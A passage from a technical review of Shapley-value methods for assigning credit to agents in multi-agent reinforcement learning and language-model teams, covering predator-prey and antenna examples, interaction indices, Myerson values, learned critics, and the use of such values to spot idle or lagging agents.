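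### One hunt and one base station

Ruggeri and colleagues plotted the local values for one episode of the predator-prey game. The prey moves at random, the team's penalty grows with the distance between the prey and the nearest predator, and a catch earns a bonus and ends the episode. Predator 1 starts closest to the prey and has the highest value. The prey then moves down, away from predator 1 and towards predators 0 and 2, whose values rise relative to predator 1's. From about step 5, predator 0's value stays near zero while the other two close in.

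This is hard to see from the predators' paths alone. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such a curve to identify agents that are no longer needed and stop them to save energy. The developer should first check what happens when only predator 0 is removed from the full team, because a Shapley value near zero can also be an average of gains in some coalitions and losses in others.

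At step 14, just before the catch, the values of predators 1 and 2 drop sharply. Both are now so close to the prey that if one brakes, the other catches it almost at once, or the prey bumps into one of them. The efficiency axiom explains the drop, because it makes the local values at a state add up to $v(s,N) - v(s,\varnothing)$, and this difference is small when even three braking predators would probably catch the prey. To see which predators made the catch possible, a developer has to look at earlier steps in the curve.

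The second episode comes from the base station with three antennas and lasts 20 steps. The reward at each step is the percentage of phones with a good signal and good coverage. The antennas start at tilts of 0, 15 and 2 degrees. Antenna 1 tilts up to 4 degrees, and the other two tilt down. Each antenna serves its own phones better as the episode goes on, but all three local values fall.

The fixed length of the episode causes this decline. An antenna that adds 0.2 to the reward at every step has a local value of 4 with 20 steps left and 1 with five steps left, though it works just as well. Ruggeri and colleagues correct for this by dividing each value by the sum of all three antennas' values. The resulting shares become steady, and antenna 0 has the largest because it covers the most area. Antenna 2 gives a good signal to a higher percentage of its phones, but switching off antenna 0 would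 affect more phones.

An agent's share can fall merely because another's rises, as happened to antennas 0 and 2 in the first steps. Dividing each value by the number of steps left would avoid this problem for the antennas, giving 0.2 at every step in the example. It would not suit the predators, because their own actions determine when the episode ends.

### Global values against catches and phones

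Ruggeri and colleagues compared the global values with each agent's share of the work, measured by catches for predators and phones served for antennas. They report the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the lists of numbers are proportional.

| Test | What it compares with the values | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Predators of equal speed | Share of catches | 0.9972 |
| Predators with speeds 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 | Share of catches | 0.9987 |
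| Antennas with 20 phones each | Share of phones | 0.9995 |
| Antennas with 4, 8 and 16 phones | Share of phones | 0.9997 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because an equal split among the three antennas would score a perfect 1 when each has 20 phones and 0.88 when they have 4, 8 and 16. The case with unequal numbers of phones provides the best evidence, because the researchers placed the phones themselves and the values clearly beat an equal split.

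Heuillet and colleagues found that the fastest predator contributed most and the slowest least. Ruggeri and colleagues used the same three speeds, but neither the catches nor the Shapley values followed them. They suggest that a predator with a low top speed may be easier to manoeuvre, or that the policies may be poor, but they did not test either explanation. Training several teams at the same speeds, as Heuillet and colleagues did with five, would help to separate an effect of speed from chance variation in training. In both studies the values followed the catches, as expected, because they measure what the trained policies achieve rather than what the predators are physically capable of.

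### From the rest of an episode to a single action

A local value is still an average over everything that might happen after the chosen moment. If a robot takes a foolish risk and no harm results, its local value reflects the risk rather than the lucky outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) instead explains the outcome that actually occurred, treating a single agent's actions at different time steps as the players.

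One method replaces some of the recorded actions with actions drawn from a baseline policy and replays the episode. Wherever the replay is in the same state and takes the same action as the original, it reuses the recorded random events. Elsewhere it draws new ones. The payoff is the recorded return minus the return of the replay. The baseline can be random behaviour, an older policy or the agent's own policy, and the choice affects what the credit measures. With the agent's own policy, an action gets credit only if it did better than the agent's usual behaviour.

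Their test case has two branches, and the agent's first action selects one. In the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. In the luck branch, a coin toss determines it. If these are the only two actions, the agent acts at random, and its own policy is the baseline, then after a win in the skill branch the last action gets 0.375 and the first gets 0.125. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the reward of 1 and the agent's average reward of 0.5.

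Li and colleagues report zero credit for the last action in the luck branch, but their rule, applied literally, gives this result only on average. The rule requires a new coin toss whenever the replacement differs from the original action, so the last action gets about 0.19 credit after a lucky win and the same amount of blame after a loss. A developer who examines one lucky episode could therefore mistake some luck for skill.

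In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) treat each agent's action at each step as a separate player. They study three simulated societies of language-model agents: an economy with volatile inflation, a stock market with violent price swings and a social network that becomes polarised. The payoff is the level of risk at the end. To compute it for a set of actions, they replay those actions exactly and replace all others with actions that experts have marked as safe. An average run of the economy has 10 agents and 34 steps, so the credit is divided among about 340 players.

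Because Shapley values can be added up, the same calculation gives totals for each step, each agent and each kind of behaviour. In the economy, the steps that account for most of the risk came well before the event, with a typical gap of 46% to 79% of the run, depending on the language model. In the market and the social network, most of the risk arose shortly before the event.

Tang and colleagues tested the Shapley values by replacing the ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones. In the market, this reduced risk by 51% to 78%, compared with 22% to 64% for AgenTracer, the strongest competing method. In the social network, the two methods did about equally well. The test somewhat favours the Shapley values because they are calculated from a payoff that uses the same safe replacements.

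Their conclusion that a small group of agents typically drives such events has weaker support. They base it on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, which was often above 0.4, a level they call high. But if the contributions of 20 agents were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the Gini coefficient of their absolute values would be about 0.39. The social network, which has 20 agents, had coefficients between 0.33 and 0.40, so its contributions were no more unequal than chance would produce. The claim has better support in the economy, where the coefficients for ten agents were between 0.46 and 0.61.

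Who counts as a driver can also depend on which agents a study includes. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous relative of the Shapley value to divide measures of online activity among 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. For one topic, the tenth of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of the total. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, the same tier accounted for 48%. Much of this increase is expected because such samples overrepresent popular users. The paper also warns that a large share does not mean the event would have failed to happen without those users.

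### Whether teammates react

The methods so far differ in what the other agents do when one agent's behaviour changes. In Ruggeri and colleagues' rollouts, teammates see the new situation and respond, whereas in Tang and colleagues' rollouts, the other agents repeat their recorded actions or take the safe ones. Suppose one trader's panic sale frightens nine others into selling. With replayed actions, the first trader gets credit only for its own sale's effect on the market, and the other nine get credit for their own sales. If the others could react, the first trader would also get credit for starting the panic.

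*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two routes. Its method changes one action in a recorded episode and splits the effect on the outcome into a part that passes through later decisions and a part that passes through the environment. A Shapley value then divides the first part among the agents. In one simulated case of sepsis treatment, a clinician accepted an AI system's advice at step 10 and the treatment later failed. Overriding the advice would have had an 82% chance of success. About 46% of the effect of overriding came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition.

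A second experiment shows how such a division can miss a coordinator. A language model, the planner, instructs two robots, and the researchers make one robot pick up the wrong object. The planner responds by sending that robot to a different destination. The planner's share of the effect is still zero, because it cannot move anything itself and the robot that follows its instruction gets all the credit. The other robot also gets zero, because it doesn't react, so the score alone does not distinguish an agent that redirects its teammate from one that ignores it.

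### Measuring how two agents depend on each other

An agent's role is a lasting pattern in what it does for its team, defined by the situations in which the agent matters and the teammates whose success depends on it. A single Shapley value captures very little of this. In the warehouse, robots A and B each have a value of 4.33, but these values could equally describe two robots with separate jobs or two that can replace each other.

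The Shapley interaction index measures such dependence between pairs. For players $i$ and $j$, *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives it as

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\Big],$$

where $s$ is the number of players in $S$. The bracket is the change in $i$'s marginal contribution when $j$ is already there. The formula is symmetric, so it is also the change in $j$'s contribution when $i$ is there.

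The index for A and B averages over two coalitions, the empty one and C alone, each with weight 1/2. Without C, A adds 10 parcels if B is absent and nothing if B is present, a change of −10. With C, A adds 6 if B is absent and nothing if B is present, a change of −6. The index is therefore −8.

*A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) suggests judging the size of an index by comparing it with the pair's joint Shapley value, which is calculated by treating the two agents as one player. Together, A and B add 10 parcels to an empty warehouse and 6 when C is there, so their joint value is the average, 8. Their index of −8 is the negative of this value, which means they are perfect substitutes and either one can do everything the pair can do. When an index equals the joint value, the two agents achieve nothing unless both are present. The two language-model agents from *Stronger-MAS*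 come close to this, with an index of 70.5 and a joint value of 96.

A negative index can also mean that one agent hinders another, although *TN-SHAP-G* describes it as a sign of redundancy. Robots A and C have nothing in common, but their index is −2 because C gets in A's way and lowers what A can add. The individual Shapley values help to distinguish hindrance from redundancy, since A and B both have positive values while C's is negative. The comparison with the joint value no longer works for a pair like A and C, since their joint value is only 1.

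*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicate agents in teams of language models. In a five-agent team for office tasks, two agents both handled customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. Scoring each agent by removing it alone gave most of the team a score near zero. Shapley values still credited these agents for their work in smaller teams, and the two rankings agreed poorly, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50. Neither score identifies which agents duplicate each other, but the interaction index could, using the payoffs the researchers had already computed.

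For small teams, the index adds no simulations to an exact Shapley calculation, because both use the same coalitions. *Det-MASO* (Wu and Yang, 2026) computes it this way for a team of at most five neural networks that rank stocks. Each network specialises in one type of market, and the payoff is how well the coalition's combined ranking predicts later returns. In larger teams, the number of pairs also becomes a problem. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, each with its own estimate and error.

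### Specialists, duplicates and supporters

The index can also be computed at a single moment by using $v(s,C)$ as the payoff. Suppose robot D holds a door open while robot E carries six parcels through it, and neither can deliver anything alone. At the start, each has a local value of 3 and their index is +6, so one cannot tell from these numbers which robot carries the parcels. Once E is through the door, it can finish without D, so E's value rises to 6 while D's value and the index both fall to zero. D contributes only until E is through the door, while E contributes throughout, as one would expect of a supporter and the teammate it helps.

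Local values and interactions together suggest the following patterns:

| Role | Local value over an episode | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | High when the situation calls for its skill, low otherwise | Near zero with agents whose jobs are separate |
| Duplicate | Similar to that of another agent | Strongly negative with that agent |
| Supporter | High before a teammate succeeds, low by the time it does | Positive with that teammate |

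Both columns are needed to interpret predator 0's curve. Its value was substantial until step 5 and then fell to almost nothing. Predator 0 may have been a supporter that drove the prey towards the others, or a spare chaser that the prey happened to leave behind. A positive interaction with predators 1 and 2 in the first few steps would favour the supporter explanation, and a negative one would favour the spare chaser explanation. Ruggeri and colleagues did not report interactions, but this version of the game is deterministic, so eight rollouts from each state, one for each coalition, would be enough to compute them.

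One episode is not enough to establish a role. If two robots take turns holding the door, each looks like a supporter in half the episodes, but neither has a fixed role. A developer should therefore compare curves from many episodes, lined up by events such as a delivery or a catch. Averaging by step number would blur the patterns, because the same event can happen at step 5 in one episode and step 50 in another.

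A supporter may also affect its teammates' decisions before it affects the reward. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) proposes Intended Cooperation Values to measure this. The method carries out the agents' chosen actions one at a time, in random order, and records how each action changes the policies of the agents still waiting to act. In the paper's example, one player steps on a key that unlocks a shorter path. The second player had been dividing its probability between two moves, but now strongly prefers the open path. The first player gets credit for making this choice clearer.

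Such a score can be computed from the policies alone, which makes it useful when nobody has defined a numerical reward. But an agent that is certain about its next move is not always in a good position. For example, a robot may be certain because a teammate has backed it into a corner and left it only one move. Where a reward is available, comparing this score with a reward-based measure would help to tell support from obstruction.

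### Teams in which not everyone can communicate

Some agents matter because they connect others. Suppose robots A and B can deliver six parcels if they coordinate, but their radios are too weak to reach each other, so robot R relays their messages. If the payoff function ignores the radios and assigns the pair AB a value of six parcels, A and B each have a Shapley value of 3 and R has a value of 0.

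The Myerson value, which Roger Myerson introduced in 1977, takes the connections into account. It starts from a graph $g$ whose links join the agents that can communicate directly. As *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) explains, a coalition that the graph splits into separate parts is worth the sum of what those parts achieve:

$$v^g(S) = \sum_{K \in S/g} v(K),$$

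where $S/g$ is the set of connected parts of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this new game. Without R, robots A and B form two separate parts and deliver nothing, so all three robots are necessary and each gets 2 parcels.

This is the only rule that satisfies both component efficiency and fairness, according to *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025). Component efficiency requires the members of each connected part of the team to share exactly what that part achieves. Fairness requires that removing a link changes the values of the two agents at its ends by the same amount. If the link between A and R breaks, the team delivers nothing, and the values of A and R each fall by 2 parcels.

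The graph can save computation. Ten agents in a chain form only 55 connected coalitions, compared with 1,023 non-empty coalitions overall. A central agent linked to nine others still gives 521, and if every agent can communicate with every other, the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. The graph can be unnecessary when coalitions are evaluated with rollouts. If the simulator blocks R's messages when R is absent, the pair AB will fail in the simulation and R will get its credit from the ordinary Shapley formula.

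Adding up the payoffs of separate groups works for counts of parcels, but not for every payoff. For example, if two groups of language models each solve 60% of a set of tasks, their combined success rate cannot be 120%. To find the combined rate, the developer needs a rule for combining the groups' answers and has to measure how many tasks the combined answers solve.

In practice, the choice between these values may matter little. Lu and colleagues compared Shapley values, Myerson values and Owen values, which account for groups within a team, on language-model teams with four communication structures. The three methods mostly ranked the agents alike, with average correlations of 0.76 to 1.0. Whether the researchers removed an agent or replaced its language model had a larger effect. In a Minecraft planning task with a central orchestrator, removing agents mainly measured how much the team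 needed each position. This concentrated the credit on a few agents, since the team could hardly work without its orchestrator. Replacing an agent's model while keeping its position mainly measured how much the choice of model mattered, and the credit was spread almost evenly.

An agent's role also depends on the payoff, since the same agent can help the team on one measure and hurt it on another. Lu and colleagues studied a medical team of language models, replacing one agent's model at a time, and scored the team on both diagnosis and ethical reasoning. Replacing the specialist agent's model slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain from replacing any agent's model.

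## Shapley credits learned during training

A learning algorithm needs a credit for every agent at every step of thousands of episodes. Running new rollouts from each step would take far more simulation than the training itself. The first methods that trained teams with Shapley values therefore estimated those values with a neural network.

### Shapley Q-value

Wang and colleagues built their method, Shapley Q-value, on a common design called actor-critic. Each agent has an actor, which is the network that represents its policy, and a critic, which is a network that estimates how good its actions are. Training shifts the actor towards actions that the critic estimates to be better. The critics take the whole state and every agent's actions as input, and are used only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own policy.

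In state $s$, agent $i$'s marginal contribution to coalition $C$ is the difference between two expected returns:

$$\Phi_i(s, C) = Q(s, a_{C \cup \{i\}}) - Q(s, a_C),$$

where $a_C$ stands for the actions of the coalition's members. Wang and colleagues considered it difficult and unstable to learn both returns and subtract them, so their network estimates the difference directly. For each agent, the algorithm takes these steps:

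1. Draw $M$ random coalitions with the Shapley weights.
2. For each coalition, feed the network the state and the joint action, with zeros in place of the actions of all agents outside the coalition except $i$.
3. Average the $M$ outputs to get the agent's credit, $Q_i(s,a)$.
4. Adjust the agent's policy in the direction that raises this credit.

The network also has to learn, and the environment supplies only the team's reward. Wang and colleagues use the efficiency axiom here: whatever the individual credits are, they must add up to the team's return. The network therefore learns by reducing the error

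$$\Big(r + \gamma \sum_i Q_i(s', a') - \sum_i Q_i(s, a)\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and joint action. The credits now should sum to this reward plus the discounted sum of the credits one step later.

This error depends only on the sum of the credits, so it doesn't determine how they are divided among the agents. In the warehouse, for a return of 6, credits of 2, 2 and 2 give the same error as the true Shapley values of 4.33, 4.33 and −2.67. More training data would not help, because all agents act in every episode and the data therefore never include the return of a partial team.

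The method still trained teams well. In Traffic Junction, where up to 20 cars must cross intersections without colliding, it completed 87.0% of episodes on the hardest version without a collision, compared with 85.3% for the best of four competing methods, by Foerster and colleagues. Its lead was about one percentage point on the medium version, and another method was slightly ahead on the easy version. In a task where three agents spread out over three targets, Shapley Q-value learned faster than its competitors. Drawing more coalitions sped up learning further, but a single coalition led to nearly the same final performance, so Wang and colleagues used $M = 1$ in the other tests.

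### Replacing actions in a critic for the whole team

In 2021, Li and colleagues objected that Shapley Q-value treats agents as if they acted one after another. Their method, Shapley Counterfactual Credits, drops the network for marginal contributions and trains one central critic, which estimates the team's return from every agent's observations and actions.

The method removes an agent by replacing its action with a vector of zeros and keeping its observation. The agent's marginal contribution is the critic's estimate with its real action minus the estimate with zeros. In both estimates, some teammates' actions are also set to zero. The agent's own network learns to predict its average contribution for the action it took, and the agent favours actions with high predicted contributions.

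A coalition's payoff now takes one evaluation of the critic instead of an episode. Eight agents form only 256 coalitions, although they can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Li and colleagues describe the exact calculation as growing factorially, which is true only of the number of orders. Sampling five sets of teammates per agent takes at most 80 evaluations. Four samples were enough in a test on one map, but the researchers chose five for stability.

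Unlike the sum of credits in Shapley Q-value, a central critic can learn something about how to divide the return, because agents try different actions during training and the critic is fitted to the results. The zero vector is a weaker point. Under the usual encoding, where a 1 marks the chosen action, a vector of zeros represents no action, so the critic's estimate for it is a guess about an input that never appeared in training. The credit also covers only one step, since the critic's estimate assumes that everyone acts normally afterwards. It therefore measures the worth of an action, whereas the local values of Ruggeri and colleagues measure the worth of an agent's presence for the rest of the episode.

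Li and colleagues tested the method in battles from the computer game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. The table gives average win rates in per cent. The column for the best other method shows the highest score among five competitors, not counting Shapley Q-value.

| Battle | Shapley Counterfactual Credits | Best other method | Shapley Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3, one unit type | 99 | 100 | 65 |
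| 8 against 8, one unit type | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 against 5, two unit types | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| 9 against 9, three unit types | 60 | 90 | 2 |
| 8 against 8, two unit types | 90 | 80 | 1 |
| 8 against 9, two unit types | 20 | 5 | 0 |

The method had its clearest advantage in the last two battles, where some units have to shield others. It did poorly in the nine-against-nine battle. Li and colleagues attribute this, without having tested it, to a single powerful enemy unit that every agent should attack first, which makes cooperation less important.

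They tested what the Shapley calculation adds by comparing it with a simpler credit that replaces one agent's action at a time, but only on the three easiest battles. The Shapley version did better in two of them, and its results varied less between runs. For the hard battles, the closest available comparison is with QPD, which uses the same critic design but divides the critic's output using gradients. Agents trained with Shapley credits won more often than those trained with QPD in the last two battles (90% versus 80%, and 20% versus 5%) but less often in the battle of nine against nine (60% versus 72%).

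### What a Shapley share encourages

Wang and colleagues argue that the team reaches its highest return when every agent maximises its own Shapley value. Their proof assumes that two groups with no members in common always achieve at least as much together as their separate results added up. Robots A and B break this condition because each delivers ten parcels alone, but together they deliver only ten.

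Shapley credits can give an agent the wrong incentive even when they are exact. An agent's policy affects the payoff of every coalition that contains it. The full team is only one of these coalitions and, with $n$ agents, has a weight of $1/n$ in the Shapley value. The rest of the weight goes to partial teams that never play, so the agent also learns to do well when some of its teammates are absent.

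Robot D, which holds the door while robot E carries six parcels through it, has a Shapley value of 3. Suppose D could instead carry five parcels through a side entrance, leaving E stuck behind the closed door. D would then add five parcels whether it arrives first or second, so its value would rise to 5. An agent trained on exact Shapley values would abandon the door, and the team would deliver five parcels instead of six. The difference reward gives D 6 for holding the door and 5 for carrying, so here it encourages D to hold the door.

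A fair division of a result can therefore be a poor target for learning. The case for training with Shapley credits is based on experiments. The credits may give each agent a clearer signal than the common reward, and that benefit may outweigh the distortion.

### Training teams of language models

According to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers extended these methods in several ways in 2022. One group proved that a Shapley value exists for sequential games with a team reward. Another estimated coalition payoffs with learned models of the environment, and a third used Shapley values to decide which agents should communicate. The paper also says that such algorithms are notorious for unstable learning because they have to learn the values of so many coalitions.

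Language-model teams offer a way around this problem. Their work is text, so a program can often remove one agent's part and score the rest without a critic. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) still described using Shapley credits to train such teams as an open challenge. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) instead used Shapley values to guide self-interested language-model agents as they bargain over how to share a reward.

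*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of Shapley values in training. Its agents search software documentation for pairs of passages that contradict each other, and the team submits every pair that any agent reports. A coalition's payoff is the score of its members' pooled reports. Four agents form 16 coalitions, and scoring them takes no new rollouts, so the Shapley values are exact for this payoff.

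In one of the paper's examples, there are four contradictions to find. The team gains 0.25 for each real contradiction it finds and loses 0.0625 for each false one it reports. Agent 1 reports two real contradictions, agent 2 reports one of the same two and a false one, and agent 3 reports three false ones. The team scores 0.25, and a shared reward gives this amount to every agent, including agent 3. The Shapley values are 0.375, 0.0625 and −0.1875, because agents 1 and 2 split the credit for the contradiction they both found and each false report lowers only the value of the agent that made it.

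The payoff does not account for the help agents give each other through messages. For example, agent 2 might find a contradiction only because of something agent 1 wrote. The method therefore passes half of an agent's share, if positive, to the agents whose messages its work cites. The final reward combines the adjusted shares with the team's score.

He and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in groups of four for 40 steps, using the F1 score as the payoff. F1 combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of contradictions found. On new documentation, groups of four scored as follows, in per cent:

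| Reward used in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3 | 6.2 | 10.5 |
| Each agent's own success | 12.2 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Team score | 15.3 | 8.3 | 10.9 |
| Shapley credit | 58.4 | 9.2 | 15.9 |

Rewarding agents for their own success or for the team's score led them to report more pairs, many of them false. An agent trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but a group of such agents did worse than an untrained group. Shapley credit raised all three measures, though the teams still missed over 90% of the contradictions. The advantage was smaller in groups of eight, where F1 rose only from 19.5% to 20.1%. In a related experiment where each agent could open only part of the documentation, training worked almost as well without passing credit along citations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the Shapley shares.

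*Who Deserves the Reward?* relies on masking one worker at a time because a plan and its execution, unlike reports, cannot be pooled in any combination. The planner receives the average of its workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant, and all agents get a small bonus for valid use of tools. The method masks each worker once, so the number of extra runs grows only in proportion to the number of workers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, appears to mischaracterize this method when it warns of Shapley sampling whose computation grows combinatorially with the team.

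On multi-step research questions, accuracy was 47.0% with a shared reward, 47.6% with credits for the planner alone, 48.0% with credits for the workers alone, and 50.8% with credits for both. The test had only 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions, about the standard error of either score. Average accuracy over four sets of questions rose from 30.8% with a shared reward to 32.6% with credits for both. The extra runs nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% less text per question.

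Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, also start from the Shapley value but end up without it. They train one model in a team whose other three members stay fixed, and they approximate its Shapley value by the team's score minus the score without that model. Their learning algorithm compares $K$ attempts at the same question and rewards each attempt for being better than the average. If $R_j$ is the team's score on attempt $j$ and $b$ is the expected score without the model, the learning signal is

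$$(R_j - b) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(R_k - b) = R_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k.$$

The score without the model is the same for every attempt, so it cancels and nobody has to compute it. This leaves ordinary training on the team's score. A full Shapley credit would not simplify this way, because it also depends on the scores of smaller coalitions that include the model.

This plain team reward produced the best team in 21 of 24 combinations of task and collaboration method, with average gains of 4.0 to 5.4 percentage points over the untrained model. Training a model only to answer correctly by itself was less reliable. In one case it raised the model's own score by 6.2 points but lowered the team's by 3.6. The team's score can therefore be a sufficient reward when only one member learns, and Shapley credits are more useful when several agents learn together.

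### Whether learned credits explain a team

A critic that has learned to divide the team's return could be useful to a developer because it gives every agent a credit at every moment without any rollouts. Wang and colleagues suggested reading their credits this way. In a predator-prey game, predators closer to the prey tended to get more credit. The correlation between credit and the inverse of distance was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for Foerster and colleagues' method. But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in credit, and distance, like the number of catches, is only a rough guide to contribution.

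Ruggeri and colleagues trained three predators with Shapley Q-value for 5,000 episodes in their deterministic version of the game, where eight rollouts give the exact local Shapley values. Over 1,000 episodes, they used cosine similarity to compare these exact values with the learned credits, their own rollout estimates and random numbers between 0 and 1.

The learned credits were only slightly better than the random numbers, and they did not noticeably improve when the number of sampled coalitions rose from one to four. The rollout estimates were more accurate throughout and improved with more samples. The comparison with random numbers is important because random numbers can also score highly, averaging about 0.90 if the three true values are equal.

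Ruggeri and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result. One is discounting, which gives later rewards less weight in the learned credits, while the exact values count all rewards equally. With their discount factor of 0.99, a reward 14 steps away keeps 87% of its weight, and one 200 steps away, the maximum episode length, keeps 13%. Discounting could therefore distort the credits in long hunts, but it would have little effect in short ones like the 15-step hunt described earlier.

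Their other reason is that the credits depend on how well training went. The agents and the critic learn together, so a team with poor policies may also have a poor critic, and its credits then fail when a developer needs them to find out what is wrong. This is plausible, but Ruggeri and colleagues did not measure accuracy at different stages of training. Another possible explanation is that Shapley Q-value leaves open how the team's return is divided, so a critic can predict the return perfectly and still divide it wrongly. Better training would not remove this problem. It would also explain why more samples did not help, since averaging more outputs does not correct a network that is wrong about each coalition.

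The test covers one algorithm and one small task. Its result can't be used to infer the accuracy of Shapley Counterfactual Credits, which obtains its values from a different kind of critic. Some of the disagreement may also come from a difference in definition. The exact values and the rollout estimates both assume that absent predators brake until the end of the episode, whereas the learned network represents absent agents by zeros. The team was too small for sampling to save any rollouts, since four samples for each of three predators take 24 rollouts, three times as many as the exact calculation. The advantage of rollouts over learned credits has not been tested in a large team, where exact values are impractical to compute.

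After training, a learned credit takes a few network evaluations and needs no simulator, so a developer could watch the credits of a robot team while it works. But a team trained with a different algorithm lacks the critic these credits require. Rollouts can assess any team, including one that follows handwritten rules, if a simulator can return to the moment in question. They take more computation, however. Even for three predators, exact values at all 15 steps of one hunt take 120 rollouts. A developer who has both methods can scan long recordings with the learned credits and use rollouts to recompute the values at moments that look suspicious. The developer should also recompute the values at some randomly chosen moments, because a faulty critic may give ordinary credits when an agent fails.

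## Finding idle, harmful and badly trained agents

Heuillet and colleagues did not test Shapley values as a fault detector, although a low or negative value seems an obvious sign of a defective agent. They list detecting defects, in agents during training or in the data agents receive, as future work. Their experiments do include one idle agent and one agent that fell behind during training.

### An idle agent and a lagging one in Harvest

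Heuillet and colleagues trained six agents to pick apples in Harvest, on a map of 39 by 15 squares that starts with 159 apples. They suspected that six agents were too many for such a small map. With no-op as the stand-in, five agents had nearly equal Shapley values and the sixth, Agent 5, had a value close to zero. Watching the game, the researchers saw Agent 5 wander without picking apples and sometimes hit the edge of the map, which loses points.

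They then deleted Agent 5 from the map and left the other policies unchanged. The team's reward stayed at about 450 units, and the Shapley values of the remaining five agents barely changed. The stable values are stronger evidence of idleness than the stable reward. Removing an agent that adds nothing to any coalition leaves the other agents' values unchanged. Removing one of two interchangeable agents can also leave the reward unchanged, but it raises the value of the other one. In the warehouse, B's value rises from 4.33 to 8 when A leaves.

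Heuillet and colleagues suggest that training only five agents could therefore be enough. They did not train such a team, and one of its five agents might also have been idle. The experiment also does not show why Agent 5 was idle. The map may have had no room for a sixth picker, or Agent 5 may have learned a poor policy. A developer could find out by giving Agent 5 a copy of a successful teammate's policy. If the team's reward then rose, there was work for a sixth agent and Agent 5 had been badly trained.

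In another Harvest experiment, Heuillet and colleagues computed Shapley values every 1,000 training episodes and compared them with measures of the whole group. One measure was equality, defined as 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' individual rewards. Equality dipped at episode 2,000, but the team's total reward did not. The average Shapley value didn't dip either, because the efficiency axiom ties it to the team's reward. But agent 3 had a lower Shapley value than its teammates at that checkpoint, and the researchers concluded that its small contribution caused the dip in equality.

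The Shapley values show which agent is behind the inequality but not why it fell behind. Individual rewards would have shown this too, since calculating equality requires them. Shapley values are more useful in environments that provide only a shared reward, because a developer has no other direct way to see which agent is lagging.

### Agent Importance

Computing Shapley values at every checkpoint is slow, since each calculation can take hours. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, propose a faster score called Agent Importance. It is the difference reward averaged over time steps:

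$$\text{AI}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^t - r^t_{-i}\big),$$

where $r^t$ is the team's reward at step $t$ and $r^t_{-i}$ is the reward it would have received at that step if agent $i$ had taken a no-op.

Both rewards must be measured from the same state, but most simulators cannot undo a step. The algorithm therefore copies the environment once for each agent before every step. All agents take their chosen actions in the original, while in agent $i$'s copy, agent $i$ takes a no-op and the others act as before. Scoring $n$ agents takes $n$ extra simulated steps, so a team of 20 needs 20, whereas exact Shapley values involve about a million coalitions. In a timing test with 20 agents, computing the exact values for a single step took about two hours. The copies use a lot of memory, though, and the researchers allotted up to 200 gigabytes to their largest teams.

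Mahjoub and colleagues checked Agent Importance in two games that record individual rewards, which they hid from the agents. In Level-Based Foraging, agents of different strengths, called levels, collect food, and some items require several agents to work together. In the other, robots deliver shelves in a warehouse. For teams of four, Agent Importance correlated with both the Shapley values and the hidden rewards at about 0.98 to 1.00.

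These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers report them for each agent separately, apparently over the course of training. All three measures rise as an agent learns, so they would correlate strongly even if Agent Importance ranked the agents wrongly. Two other experiments test the ranking directly. In one, Agent Importance usually ranked the agents in the same order as their hidden rewards, though the Shapley value did so more consistently. In the other, the researchers fixed three agents' levels at 1, 2 and 3, and the scores ranked them correctly.

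The warehouse game also suits this score particularly well because the team earns its reward at the moment a robot delivers a shelf. If the robot pauses then, the reward disappears from that step, so the score comes close to counting each robot's deliveries. A robot that cleared the aisle twenty steps earlier would get no credit for it, because each comparison lasts only one step.

### Explaining a surprising benchmark result

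Mahjoub and colleagues used the score to investigate why MAA2C had outperformed MAPPO in Level-Based Foraging in an earlier benchmark. Both are learning algorithms for teams, and MAPPO should do at least as well as the simpler MAA2C. On a task with three agents and five food items, the agents trained with MAA2C had more equal scores than those trained with MAPPO. The game draws new levels in every episode, so no agent has a lasting advantage, and a team that uses all its members well should have roughly equal average scores. The uneven scores suggest that MAPPO left some agents less able to contribute.

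They found a similar pattern when they compared agents that shared one neural network with agents that each had their own. Separate networks led to more uneven scores and lower team rewards. With two of the three algorithms they examined, IQL and VDN, a few agents contributed most of the team's result.

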